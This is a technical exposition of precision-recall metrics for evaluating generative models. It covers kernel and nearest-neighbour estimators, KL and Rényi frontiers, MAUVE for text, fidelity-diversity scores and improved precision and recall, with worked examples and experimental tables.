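| Dimension d | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 64 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2,048 (Inception) | about 10⁶¹⁷ |

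In 64 dimensions, the bound is only 13% lower with 10,000 samples than with one. Reducing the dimension of the embedding would therefore tighten this guarantee far more than adding data would.

The bound is a worst case, so the error on a particular pair of distributions may be much smaller. It also applies to an idealised estimator that compares the two smoothed densities exactly, which nobody can compute in many dimensions. For the kernel classifier that users can run, Sykes and colleagues prove the same rate for the average error but not for the variation around that average. They suspect no estimator could do much better under these assumptions, but have not proved it.

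### Experiments with Gaussians

Because the theory leaves so much open, the tests with known answers carry most of the weight. Sykes and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each of two Gaussians in 64 dimensions, with centres between one and three standard deviations apart. The true precision and recall at λ = 1 are 0.62 at the smallest distance and 0.13 at the largest. They scored each estimate by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area under both the true and the estimated curve by the area under at least one of them. A perfect estimate scores 1. At the largest distance, the average scores were:

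| Setting | IPR | Nearest neighbour | Kernel | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, split | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| k = 4, no split | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| k = 100, split | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| k = 100, no split | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Raising k from 4 to 100 improved every method. At k = 100, every method also did better without the split at all four distances tested, by 0.03 to 0.20. Sykes and colleagues call the difference marginal and keep the split for its theoretical guarantee. They explain that reusing the same images pushes the curve down while an imperfect classifier pushes it up, so the two errors can cancel. Skipping the split also leaves twice as many images for each task.

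The cancellation isn't dependable. In the 2024 version of their work, Sykes and colleagues compared a Gaussian with itself, where the true frontier is the full square. The estimated extreme precision and recall fell short of 1 without a split, but the curves were very close to ideal with one. When they repeated the test of shifted Gaussians in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Inception embeddings, with a split and k = √n, all the curves were much too high.

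The next test combined dropping, inventing and re-weighting. Each distribution was a mixture of the same four well-separated Gaussians in 64 dimensions, with weights of

P = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0) and Q = (0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

The model drops the first mode, adds a fourth that is absent from the real data, and gets the proportions of the other two badly wrong. Ignoring the thin Gaussian tails, α(λ) = min(0.2λ, 0.5) + min(0.6λ, 0.1). The curve reaches a maximum precision of 0.6 and a maximum recall of 0.8, but at λ = 1 precision and recall are both only 0.3.

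The nearest-neighbour and coverage curves almost coincided with the true one. The kernel curve was also close to it, except near the extreme values. The IPR-based curve was too high and did not show the sag that re-weighting causes.

This happens because each IPR ball contains about k samples of its own set. A typical point inside a mode therefore lies in about k balls, whether the mode holds 60% of the samples or 10%. The balls are smaller where samples are denser, which cancels out the difference in density. As a result, an image in the third mode lies in about as many generated balls as real ones, although the data have six times as much probability there as the model does. If the cancellation were exact, the curve would be a rectangle with precision 0.6 and recall 0.8, the same as for a model with the right proportions, and the value at λ = 1 would be 0.6 instead of 0.3.

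### Experiments with generated images

For real generators there is no true curve to compare with, and different methods can point to different faults in the same model. Sykes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to make 40,000 images from the prompt "butterfly" and 40,000 from "blue butterfly". They treated the general set as the data and the blue set as the model's output. IPR gave an extreme precision of 0.65 and an extreme recall of 0.21, suggesting that the main fault was missing variety, while the coverage-based estimate gave 0.14 and 0.42, suggesting that it was images unlike the data. The pictures give some support to both readings, since the blue set has less variety of colour and pose but more varied backgrounds than the blue butterflies in the general set.

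When the same model generates both sets with the same prompt and settings, extreme precision and recall should be 1, so estimators can be checked against a known answer. With 40,000 landscapes per set, IPR gave 0.73 and 0.74, coverage gave 0.97 for both, and the nearest-neighbour estimate with a split gave 1 for both. This favours the nearest-neighbour estimate, but the check can't detect a tendency to overestimate, because no estimate can exceed 1.

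The truncation experiment with StyleGAN2, described earlier, gives more encouraging results for summaries of the whole curve. As ψ changed, the area under the curve and the precision at 5% recall, like the F scores, followed the same pattern with every embedding and estimator that Sykes and colleagues used. Even with random weights, the object-recognition network VGG16 gave results very similar to those from its trained version and from DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one network's training, but the agreement doesn't show that the values are right.

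A hybrid test brings back a known answer while staying closer to real images. Sykes and colleagues took the DINOv2 embeddings of 50,000 real faces and of 50,000 generated faces at each truncation level. They projected them onto the d directions in which the real faces vary most, fitted a Gaussian to each set, and drew new samples from those Gaussians. They then ran three comparisons:

| Comparison | True frontier in many dimensions | Result |
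|---|---|---|
| Real faces against truncated faces | Shrinks towards the origin | IPR clearly best |
| A truncated set against itself | Full square | IPR much too low, nearest neighbour and coverage better |
| Two mixtures that share one of their two modes | Square up to (0.5, 0.5) | IPR steady, nearest neighbour and coverage fall towards an IoU of 0 |

In the comparison of real and truncated faces, the nearest-neighbour curve with a split had an IoU of about 0.9 in two dimensions but only 0.3 in 50. IPR did well there partly because it tends to give low values and the true curve was low. It did badly when a set was compared with itself because the true curve was as high as possible.

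The shared-mode comparison was meant to favour neither tendency. Its true frontier encloses an area of about 0.25, so even an estimate that filled the whole square would have an IoU of 0.25. The curves that scored near 0 were therefore far too low. According to the theory, only versions without a split can produce curves this low on average.

No method was best in every test, as Sykes and colleagues conclude. IPR missed the re-weighting in the four-mode mixture but gave the most stable curve in the shared-mode test. The nearest-neighbour and coverage curves detected the re-weighting but were less stable in the shared-mode test.

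The classifier identity can help users choose between methods on real images. When the data are split into training and test sets, every method overstates the curve on average, so the lowest curve is the closest to the truth, apart from sampling noise. A user can run a trained classifier, a nearest-neighbour rule and a kernel rule on the same test images and keep whichever makes the fewest weighted mistakes. The user should then compute the final curve on a different set of test images, because the chosen method may have done well on the first set by chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to versions without a split, where the curve may be low only because the classifier was tested on its training images.

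### Summarising a curve

A full curve is awkward to put in a table of results. Besides the F scores, Sykes and colleagues discuss three ways to summarize it. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect model and 0 when the two distributions do not overlap. The PR median is the point, described earlier, where a ray from the origin cuts that area in half. Precision at 5% recall is the highest precision the model attains at a recall of 0.05, or 0 if it never reaches that recall. Recall at 5% precision is defined the same way, with precision and recall swapped.

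The exact values for some of the earlier examples show where each summary is useful:

| Model | Area | PR median (precision, recall) | Precision at 5% recall | Recall at 5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-outcome example | 0.49 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 80% one kind, 20% the other | 0.84 | 0.75, 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Second kind once in a thousand | 0.50 | 0.99, 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Half the data missing | 0.50 | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
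| Half the output foreign | 0.50 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Realistic, but covers 1% of the data | 0.01 | 1, 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Missing data and foreign output both give an area of 0.50 in the table, so the area, like FID, can't be used to tell them apart. Re-weighting also lowers the area, to 0.84 for the 80/20 model.

The values at 5% exclude thin tails, which is their main advantage over the extremes. For the Gaussians with centres three standard deviations apart, extreme precision is 1 but precision at 5% recall is 0.29. The drawback is a sudden jump at the cut-off. A generator that makes perfect images gets a precision of 1 if they cover 6% of the data, but 0 if they cover 4%. Under heavy truncation, precision at 5% recall therefore changes with recall even more abruptly than F1/8 does.

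The PR median is the only one of these summaries that reflects re-weighting, separates missing data from foreign output, and still gives full precision to the realistic model that covers 1% of the data. For any rectangular frontier, it is the corner. If a packed model also gets the proportions wrong within the small region it covers, its median precision will be lower. The experiments on StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion report the area, the F scores and the values at 5%, but not the PR median, so it has not been tested on curves estimated from real generators.

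## Frontiers based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, and text

The methods in the previous sections all estimate the 2018 curve, which is defined using a distribution μ that P and Q share. Djolonga and colleagues also use a third distribution, R, but they use a divergence to measure how far R is from P and from Q. They plot one divergence against the other and keep the pairs for which no other R lowers both. One choice of divergence gives the 2018 curve, and another is the basis of MAUVE, a score for generated text.

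### Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from R is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(ω) log(P(ω)/R(ω)).

The ratio P(ω)/R(ω) is how many times more likely an outcome is under P than under R, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over draws from P. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and infinite if P produces an outcome that R never produces. Swapping P and R generally changes the value.

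The Rényi divergence adds a setting s, called the order:

D_s(P‖R) = (1/(s − 1)) log Σ P(ω)^s R(ω)^(1−s).

As s approaches 1, this becomes KL. Raising s puts more weight on the outcomes with the largest ratios, and in the limit of infinite order only the largest counts:

D_∞(P‖R) = log max P(ω)/R(ω).

For P = (0.5, 0.5) and R = (0.8, 0.2), the ratios P/R are 0.625 and 2.5. With natural logarithms, KL(P‖R) is 0.22 and the infinite-order Rényi divergence is log 2.5, or 0.92.

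### How the 2018 frontier fits in

Djolonga and colleagues prove geometrically that the infinite-order frontier is the 2018 frontier, but the condition for an attainable pair gives a shorter route. If R is the shared part, then αR(ω) can't exceed Q(ω) for any outcome. The largest possible precision is therefore the smallest value of Q(ω)/R(ω), and recall follows in the same way from P:

α = exp(−D_∞(R‖Q)) and β = exp(−D_∞(R‖P)).

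Lowering a divergence raises the matching share, so the same choices of R are best in both plots. In the ones-and-sevens example, where P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), choosing R = P gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2.5 = 0.4, as before. At the other end of the family, as the order approaches 0, exp(−D_s(P‖Q)) approaches Q(supp P), the usual formula for extreme precision.

A softer divergence such as KL averages over all outcomes instead of depending on the worst one. Suppose the data contain 100 equally common kinds of image, and the model produces one of them at a tenth of the right rate and the rest in equal numbers. On the 2018 frontier, precision at full recall is 0.1, although giving up 1% of recall raises it to 1. The KL counterpart, exp(−KL(P‖Q)), is 0.99. This measure is more stable, but it is no longer a share of anything, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the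 images have a match.

The position of R matters too. With R first, as in D(R‖P) and D(R‖Q), R must stay where both P and Q have probability. With R second, as in KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), it must cover everything that either of them produces. MAUVE uses the second form, for which the best choices of R are simply mixtures of P and Q,

R_w = wP + (1 − w)Q, with w between 0 and 1.

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, give a short proof. For any R,

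w KL(P‖R) + (1 − w) KL(Q‖R) = w KL(P‖R_w) + (1 − w) KL(Q‖R_w) + KL(R_w‖R).

Only the last term depends on R, and it reaches its minimum of 0 when R = R_w. So no other R can lower both divergences at once. The mixtures also keep both divergences finite, which matters for text because KL(P‖Q) is infinite if people ever write something the model can't produce.

### MAUVE step by step

The calculation in *MAUVE* runs as follows:

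1. Collect human texts and generated texts. The main experiments used 5,000 of each, and the web texts ran to at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 words.
2. Embed every text with a language model, by default GPT-2 Large.
3. Pool the embeddings, group them into 500 clusters with k-means, and turn the counts into two histograms, as in the 2018 procedure.
4. For a grid of values of w, mix the histograms into R_w and compute KL(Q‖R_w) and KL(P‖R_w).
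5. Plot the points (exp(−c KL(Q‖R_w)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_w))) with c = 5, and take the area under the curve.

The first coordinate is lowered by text unlike human writing, and the second by human writing that the model fails to cover. For the two-bin example of ones and sevens, the points are:

| w | R_w | KL(Q‖R_w) | KL(P‖R_w) | Point for c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.223 | (1, 0.33) |
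| 0.25 | (0.725, 0.275) | 0.015 | 0.113 | (0.93, 0.57) |
| 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.054 | 0.047 | (0.76, 0.79) |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.113 | 0.011 | (0.57, 0.94) |
| near 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0 | (0.38, 1) |

The area under this curve, extended straight to the two axes, is 0.88.

Swapping P and Q leaves the area under the MAUVE curve unchanged. A model that misses half the data and a model with half its output outside the data distribution both score 0.28 if they are otherwise faithful. The MAUVE score, like FID, therefore can't distinguish these two faults, although the curve it is computed from can.

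The constant c sets the scale of the scores. With c = 1, the two-bin example scores 0.99 instead of 0.88. If the two histograms share no clusters, the points are ((1 − w)^c, w^c), and the area is 0.5 for c = 1 but 1/252, or 0.004, for c = 5. Setting c = 5 therefore spreads the scores over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. According to *MAUVE*, c changes the values but not the order of the models. This is guaranteed when one model's curve lies entirely above the other's, but not when the curves cross.

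### Agreement with human judgement

*MAUVE* tests its score on web text generated by four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods. Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, which resembles truncation in image generators. Crowd workers compared pairs of texts drawn from these eight settings and from human writers.

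MAUVE's rank correlation with the workers' judgments was 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.857 for how sensible it was and 0.810 for how interesting it was. A common alternative, which compares how predictable generated and human texts are to a language model, had correlations of 0.810, 0.738 and 0.643, respectively.

With only eight settings, a correlation of 0.952 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking changed places. Pillutla and colleagues report that the workers preferred ancestral sampling from the largest model to nucleus sampling from the medium one, and ancestral sampling from the second-largest to nucleus sampling from the smallest. MAUVE ranked both pairs the other way, so it may favour nucleus sampling more than people do. The longer study also reports a lower correlation with human-likeness, 0.857, for the worst case, in which every score moves by one standard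 deviation in the least favourable direction.

Other tests used differences researchers already knew about. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces repetitive text. For the largest model, its MAUVE score was 0.016, compared with 0.882 for ancestral sampling and 0.940 for nucleus sampling. MAUVE also fell as texts got longer and drifted off topic, whereas the Fréchet distance improved.

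A higher MAUVE score doesn't always mean better text. Pillutla and colleagues cite contrastive search, which people rated above nucleus sampling although its MAUVE score was lower. They attribute this mismatch to a lack of variety, because contrastive search rarely produces the surprising words that people use. They recommend MAUVE only where a model should match both the quality and the variety of the data.

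### Clusters, smoothing and embeddings

The number of clusters has little effect on how MAUVE ranks models. With 5,000 clusters, the rank correlation with the results from the default number was still at least 0.99, even though the average cluster then holds only one text from each set, far too few for accurate histograms. The rankings probably changed so little because the text-generation settings being compared differ so much, so models of similar quality would be a harder test.

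The values themselves are less stable. Pillutla and colleagues add ½ to every count, which raised the score of ancestral sampling from the medium model from 0.373 to 0.446 without changing any ranks. They also found that small samples tend to give scores that are too high, whereas sampling noise alone would make them too low. Smoothing may be the reason, since it pulls both histograms towards the same uniform distribution. With 1,000 texts and 500 clusters, the added counts make up a fifth of each histogram. Pillutla and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 texts per set, reporting the spread over several runs, and interpreting scores only relative to one another.

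Clustering is not essential for estimating the curve. Pillutla and colleagues also used nearest neighbours, kernels, a classifier and fitted Gaussians. With the best settings, each method had a worst-case correlation of at least 0.857 with human-likeness. All except the classifier required drastically reducing the embedding's dimension first. The Gaussian version worked with 5 or 10 dimensions and deteriorated sharply at 100.

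The embedding matters much more:

| Basis for MAUVE | Worst-case correlation with human-likeness |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.928 |
| Overlap of three-token sequences | 0.500 |
| Shared subsequences with gaps | 0.286 |
| Model probabilities, no embedding | 0.371 |

GloVe assigns each word a fixed vector, whatever its context. Averaging a text's word vectors did best in this test, even though the average stays the same when the words are shuffled into nonsense. Agreement with people on these eight settings is therefore weak evidence for an embedding, because none of them contained that kind of error. The two sequence-based methods were also at a disadvantage, because their computational demands limited them to 800 and 200 texts.

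### Separate precision and recall for text

A user who wants to know which fault a language model has needs separate scores for precision and recall. Pillutla and colleagues tried improved precision and recall (IPR) on GPT-2 text, with poor results. Recall rose with model size, as they expected, but precision fell, which would mean that the smallest model wrote the most human-like text. Loosening nucleus sampling until it became ancestral sampling should have raised recall, but it raised precision and lowered recall. Every neighbour count from 1 to 25 gave the same trends.

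Le Bronnec and co-authors nevertheless adapted IPR to language models in 2024. In their version, precision estimates the share of generated text that falls within the support of the reference text, and recall estimates the share of reference text that falls within the support of the generated text. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) proposes a distance-based alternative, mainly for judging training data.

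They summarise each set of texts by weighted points, such as the centres of its clusters. Let N be the average distance from the evaluated points to their nearest reference points. Let W be the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average distance over which one must move the evaluated weight to reproduce the reference weights exactly. With κ as the average distance between two random draws from the reference points,

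fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

W is at least N because it must also fill every reference point with the right weight. Suppose the reference texts lie half at position 0 and half at position 1 on a line, so κ = 0.5:

| Evaluated texts | Fidelity | Diversity | Extreme precision | Extreme recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% at 0, 20% at 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
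| Half at 0, half at 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Diversity falls when the proportions are wrong, an error that extreme recall can't detect. But in the last row, diversity is perfect even though the evaluated set contains nothing at position 1, where half the reference texts lie. This happens because the move from 2 to 1 counts only against fidelity.

Wang and colleagues tested the metrics on ten collections of human-written text, each with ten topics. Five collections came from academic papers and five from Wikipedia. As the evaluated set grew from one topic to ten, diversity increased in every collection, while fidelity showed a significant trend in only two. Replacing topics with unrelated ones lowered fidelity. On the Wikipedia collections, the metrics of Le Bronnec and co-authors gave similar results. This is consistent with the failure on GPT-2 text, because detecting a missing topic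 in human writing is a different task from ranking generators by quality.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write variations on between 0.1% and 10% of the school mathematics problems in a standard training set, keeping the total number about the same. They trained a small language model on each of the seven resulting sets. Measured diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's accuracy on new problems. Any measure that rises steadily with the number of original problems would probably do well here, so the result supports the metric but doesn't show that it could be used to choose between training sets made in different ways.

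### Data without a standard embedding

For images and text, a user can start from a network that has already been trained and tested. Much scientific data has no such default. For example, a model might generate jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from a collision in a particle accelerator. Each jet is an unordered list of particles, and the lists vary in length, so k-means can't group them in raw form. A physicist might describe each jet by its mass and number of dense cores instead.

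Suppose half the real jets are light with one core and half are heavy with two, while the generator makes light jets with two cores and heavy jets with one. Precision and recall are both 1 if we compare only mass or only the number of cores, but both are 0 if we compare the two features together. Pillutla and colleagues note that an embedding can never increase an f-divergence. An embedding therefore can't create a difference between P and Q, but a poor choice of features can hide one, which makes the generator look better than it is.

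The features' units also affect the clusters. If mass varies by a hundred units and the number of cores by one, k-means will group the jets almost entirely by mass. Dividing each feature by its spread removes the effect of units, but it also gives every feature equal weight, which may not suit the physics. If the chosen features form no clear clusters, the user can skip clustering and measure distances between individual samples. Wang and colleagues skipped it when the embeddings of their mathematics problems showed no clear clusters.

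Simulated jets have known origins, so one can repeat the earlier check by leaving out one type of jet and seeing whether recall falls. Distorting the masses of a tenth of the jets beyond the real range should lower precision by about a tenth. If the estimate doesn't change, the features or the clusters don't capture the fault.

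## Improved precision and recall with nearest neighbours

Improved precision and recall (IPR) also works without clusters. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues designed it in 2019 to replace the clustering estimate, which fails on packed samples. IPR estimates only the two ends of the curve, extreme precision and extreme recall. The precision and recall reported in image generation papers today are usually these two numbers.

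### The algorithm

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images and embed them all with a pretrained network.
2. For each real image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, and draw a ball of that radius around it. Together, the balls approximate the support of the data.
3. Count the generated images that lie inside at least one ball. Their share of all generated images is the precision.
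4. Swap the roles. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way, and count the real images that lie inside at least one. Their share of all real images is the recall.

Let r(x) be the distance from a real image x to its k-th nearest real neighbour. A generated image y counts towards precision if ‖y − x‖ ≤ r(x) for at least one real image x.

The published pseudocode takes the (k + 1)-th smallest distance from each image, because the smallest is the image's distance of zero to itself and an image must not count as its own neighbour.

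### An example on a line

In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, five real samples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and five generated samples are at 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 6 and 7.5.

| Real sample | Radius | Ball | Generated samples inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 6, 7.5 |

Every generated sample lies in some ball, so precision is 1.

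| Generated sample | Radius | Ball | Real samples inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0, 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 to 1.4 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | none |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 7.5 | none |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 to 9 | none |

Only the real samples at 0 and 1 lie in a ball, so recall is 0.4.

Precision is perfect only because of one outlier, the real sample at 10. It is so far from the other real samples that its ball contains the generated samples at 6 and 7.5, even though neither is within 2 of any real sample. If the outlier were at 4, its ball would run only from 3 to 5, and precision would be 0.6.

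With k = 2, recall rises from 0.4 to 1. The second-nearest neighbour of the generated sample at 6 is the one at 1.4, so the radius of its ball grows from 1.5 to 4.6. The ball then contains the real samples at 2, 3 and 10.

### Why packing does not lower precision

Suppose the model collapses and generates its five samples at 1.40, 1.41, 1.42, 1.43 and 1.44. With k = 1, they all lie in the balls around the real samples at 1 and 2, so precision is 1. The balls around the generated samples have a radius of 0.01 and contain no real sample, so recall is 0.

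Packing generated samples close together does not affect precision in IPR, because IPR estimates the two supports separately. The balls around real samples depend only on the real samples, and whether a generated sample falls inside one does not depend on the other generated samples. In the clustering estimate, by contrast, packed samples change the bins used for both sets.

Recall does react to packing, sometimes too strongly. *The Fault in Our Metrics* compares 10,000 real ImageNet photographs with 50,000 others that stand in for a model's output, and gradually replaces some of the 50,000 with exact copies of the rest. With k = 3, precision stayed at about 0.76. Recall fell from 0.71 to 0.49 when 20,000 different photographs remained, and to exactly 0 when 10,000 remained. At that point each photograph appeared five times, so its third-nearest neighbour was a copy of itself and its ball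 had zero radius. The remaining photographs still came equally from all 1,000 classes, so a recall of 0 greatly exaggerates the loss of variety.

### The settings

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3 and 50,000 images per set. They embed each image using the activations after the second fully connected layer of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Its earlier convolutional layers worked considerably worse, presumably because they are more sensitive to the exact position of things in the picture, and even 50,000 photographs rarely include two with nearly the same layout. Inception-v3 features gave results very similar to those from VGG-16.

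The choice of k is a compromise. If k is too small, the balls leave gaps in the true support, and if k is too large, they extend far beyond it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose 3 because it usually kept both scores away from 0 and 1 across several data sets and GANs. *The Fault in Our Metrics* measures the effect on 10,000 images from a recent one-step generator, iMF-XL/2, using Inception features and 10,000 real images:

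| k | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The number of samples matters much less. Suppose each of N real images is the centre of a ball. If we rank the other N − 1 real images and one new image from the same distribution by their distance from one centre, the new image is equally likely to take any of the N places, so it falls inside that ball with probability k/N. It therefore lies in k of the N balls on average, whatever the values of N and the dimension.

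Precision, however, counts the images that lie in at least one ball. Some images lie in many balls and others in none, so even a perfect model scores below 1. When *The Fault in Our Metrics* used real photographs in place of generated ones, precision and recall were both about 0.5 at k = 1, and 0.76 and 0.71 at k = 3.

If the model's output differs from the data, extra real samples can lower precision because the balls around them shrink and contain fewer stray generated images. This effect fades as the dimension grows. Using five times as many samples shrinks the radii by about 55% in 2 dimensions but only 3% in 50. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) confirms this with samples from spheres, where extra samples made a visible difference in 16 dimensions but almost none above 64.

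Computing IPR for 50,000 images per set took Kynkäänniemi and colleagues about eight minutes on one graphics processor, compared with four for FID.

### What the two numbers leave out

The two ends of the frontier ignore proportions, so IPR can't detect re-weighted modes.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* shows on ImageNet that precision and recall can barely change when class proportions shift. It divides the 1,000 classes into groups of 100 and 900, then raises the smaller group's share of the comparison set from 10% to 90% while keeping every class present. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, but precision rose only from 0.757 to 0.768 and recall from 0.711 to 0.740. Because every class stayed present, an accurate estimate of extreme recall would not have changed either, though the paper treats the nearly flat recall as a failure.

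IPR did, however, measure missing modes correctly when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested it on the mixture of ten Gaussian clouds described earlier, five of which contain real data. With 20,000 samples per set and k = 3, it gave the correct precision and recall in every case. A generator that covered three of the five real clouds had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, and one that covered all five plus three others had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.625.

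Recall isn't as accurate on photographs. When *The Fault in Our Metrics* removed whole classes from the comparison set, recall fell, as it should, but not in proportion:

| Classes left | Share of the data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.754 | 0.558 |
| 250 | 25% | 0.748 | 0.454 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.752 | 0.362 |

With a tenth of the classes left, recall was still half its original value, probably because balls around images from the remaining classes also contain images from the removed ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that the recall of an untruncated StyleGAN approximates the fraction of the training set the model can reproduce. The ImageNet figures suggest that recall is better for detecting a loss of variety than for measuring how much was lost.

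### Lemons, broccoli and FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used IPR to examine BigGAN on eight ImageNet classes, four that its creators had found easy and four they had found difficult. The easy classes mostly consist of texture, while the difficult ones often involve precise shapes or human faces. For each class, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared all the training images, about 1,300, with an equal number of generated images over a range of truncation settings.

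Precision was high for the easy classes and clearly lower for the difficult ones. Recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, which means that BigGAN missed much of their variety, even though both classes had a good FID. The difficult classes had higher recall, and their generated images did show a lot of variety.

A class can have a good FID despite low recall because FID measures missing variety in absolute terms. In one dimension, with equal means, FID is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the real and generated data. If a class of similar images has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's output has 0.5, FID is 0.25. If a more varied class has a standard deviation of 4 and the output has 2, FID is 4. The model misses half the spread in both cases, but the second FID is 16 times as large.

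### Comparing versions of StyleGAN

A GAN's scores fluctuate during training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw StyleGAN's FID change by up to 14% between consecutive checks. Developers therefore save many snapshots and keep the best one. When snapshots are scored on both precision and recall, there may be no single best one, so the team kept every snapshot that no other beat on both. These snapshots form a curve on which each point is a different generator.

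They compared these curves for the standard StyleGAN and five variants, all trained on the FFHQ faces:

- StyleGAN has a layer that shows the discriminator how varied a batch of images is. Removing it raised precision and lowered recall.
- Reducing the strength of R₁ regularisation, a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, by a factor of 100 shifted the balance even further towards precision.
- Training at full resolution from the start, instead of increasing the resolution in stages, made both scores worse.
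- Shifting the discriminator's input images at random by up to 16 pixels raised precision at the expense of recall. It also improved FID slightly.
- Turning off instance normalisation, a step that rescales the generator's internal signals, raised recall. The team had not expected this. The variant also had the best FID reported for FFHQ at the time.

Apart from the random shifts, FID favoured the versions with high recall over those with high precision. A developer who used FID alone would therefore usually have chosen variety over image quality without knowing it.

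### Ways of truncating

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared seven ways of truncating StyleGAN. Truncation can act on the random input z or on the internal vector w. Both methods that acted on z gave clearly worse trade-offs between precision and recall. One of these limits each input value, much as BigGAN's truncation does. The density of z is therefore a poor indicator of image quality in StyleGAN.

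Among the methods that acted on w, rejecting vectors in low-density regions worked better than rejecting those far from the average. Moving the low-density vectors to the edge of a denser region worked better still, because it kept more of the extremes. The usual method, which pulls every vector towards the average, appeared about as good, but this was partly because it inflates precision, as described earlier.

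Replacing a random subset of the vectors with the average slightly raised recall, although this can't add variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call the increase an artefact. The replacement leaves fewer distinct images, so neighbours are farther apart and the wider balls contain more real images. The same effect may explain the small rise in recall in the ImageNet re-weighting test, where 900 classes had only 5,000 of the 50,000 images.

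### A realism score for single images

Precision gives only a yes or no for each image, so it can't rank images by quality. For that purpose, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues define a realism score for a generated image y,

R(y) = max r(x)/‖y − x‖,

where the maximum runs over the real images x. The score is at least 1 exactly when y lies inside at least one ball, and it rises as y gets closer to a real image relative to the size of that image's ball.

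Outliers are a serious problem for this score. In the example on a line, the generated sample at 1.4 has a realism of 1/0.4 = 2.5 because of the real sample at 1. The one at 7.5 is much farther from any real sample, but it scores higher, at 7/2.5 = 2.8, because the outlier's ball is so large. Without that ball, its score would be 0.22.

The realism score therefore ignores the half of the balls with the largest radii. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not apply this rule to precision because they expect few generated images to fall in the sparse regions where balls are large, so the errors hardly affect an average over thousands of images. For a single image, such an error can make the score meaningless. However, ignoring the largest balls can give a low score to a realistic but unusual image.

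"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" ranks 1,000 BigGAN images from each of several classes by realism score. Images with high scores generally showed a clear object, while the object in low-scoring images was often distorted beyond recognition. The paper also uses the score to test images along straight lines between 500,000 pairs of StyleGAN latent vectors w, where both vectors in each pair gave faces scoring at least 1. Only 2.4% of these paths had more than a quarter of their images score below 0.9. Vectors that give realistic faces seem to form a nearly convex region.

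Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rarity Score* that a high realism score doesn't mean an image is unusual, because an image in a dense region can score highly by being very close to a real one. To measure how unusual an image is, they use the radius of the smallest ball that contains it, and they give no score to images outside every ball. On the line, the sample at 1.2 has a rarity of 1 and the sample at 6 has a rarity of 7. The rarity score keeps the large balls that the realism score discards, so a faulty image near an outlier can get a high rarity score.

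### IPR in 2026

IPR is still a standard metric. *Mirai* (2026) and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) report it using the evaluation suite and reference images that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021 with their diffusion model, ADM. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) call this the most popular protocol and use it with Inception-v3 features and k = 3. The protocol's reference set for precision and recall contains 10,000 real images, whereas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) reports IPR alongside FID and a DINOv2-based version of FID.

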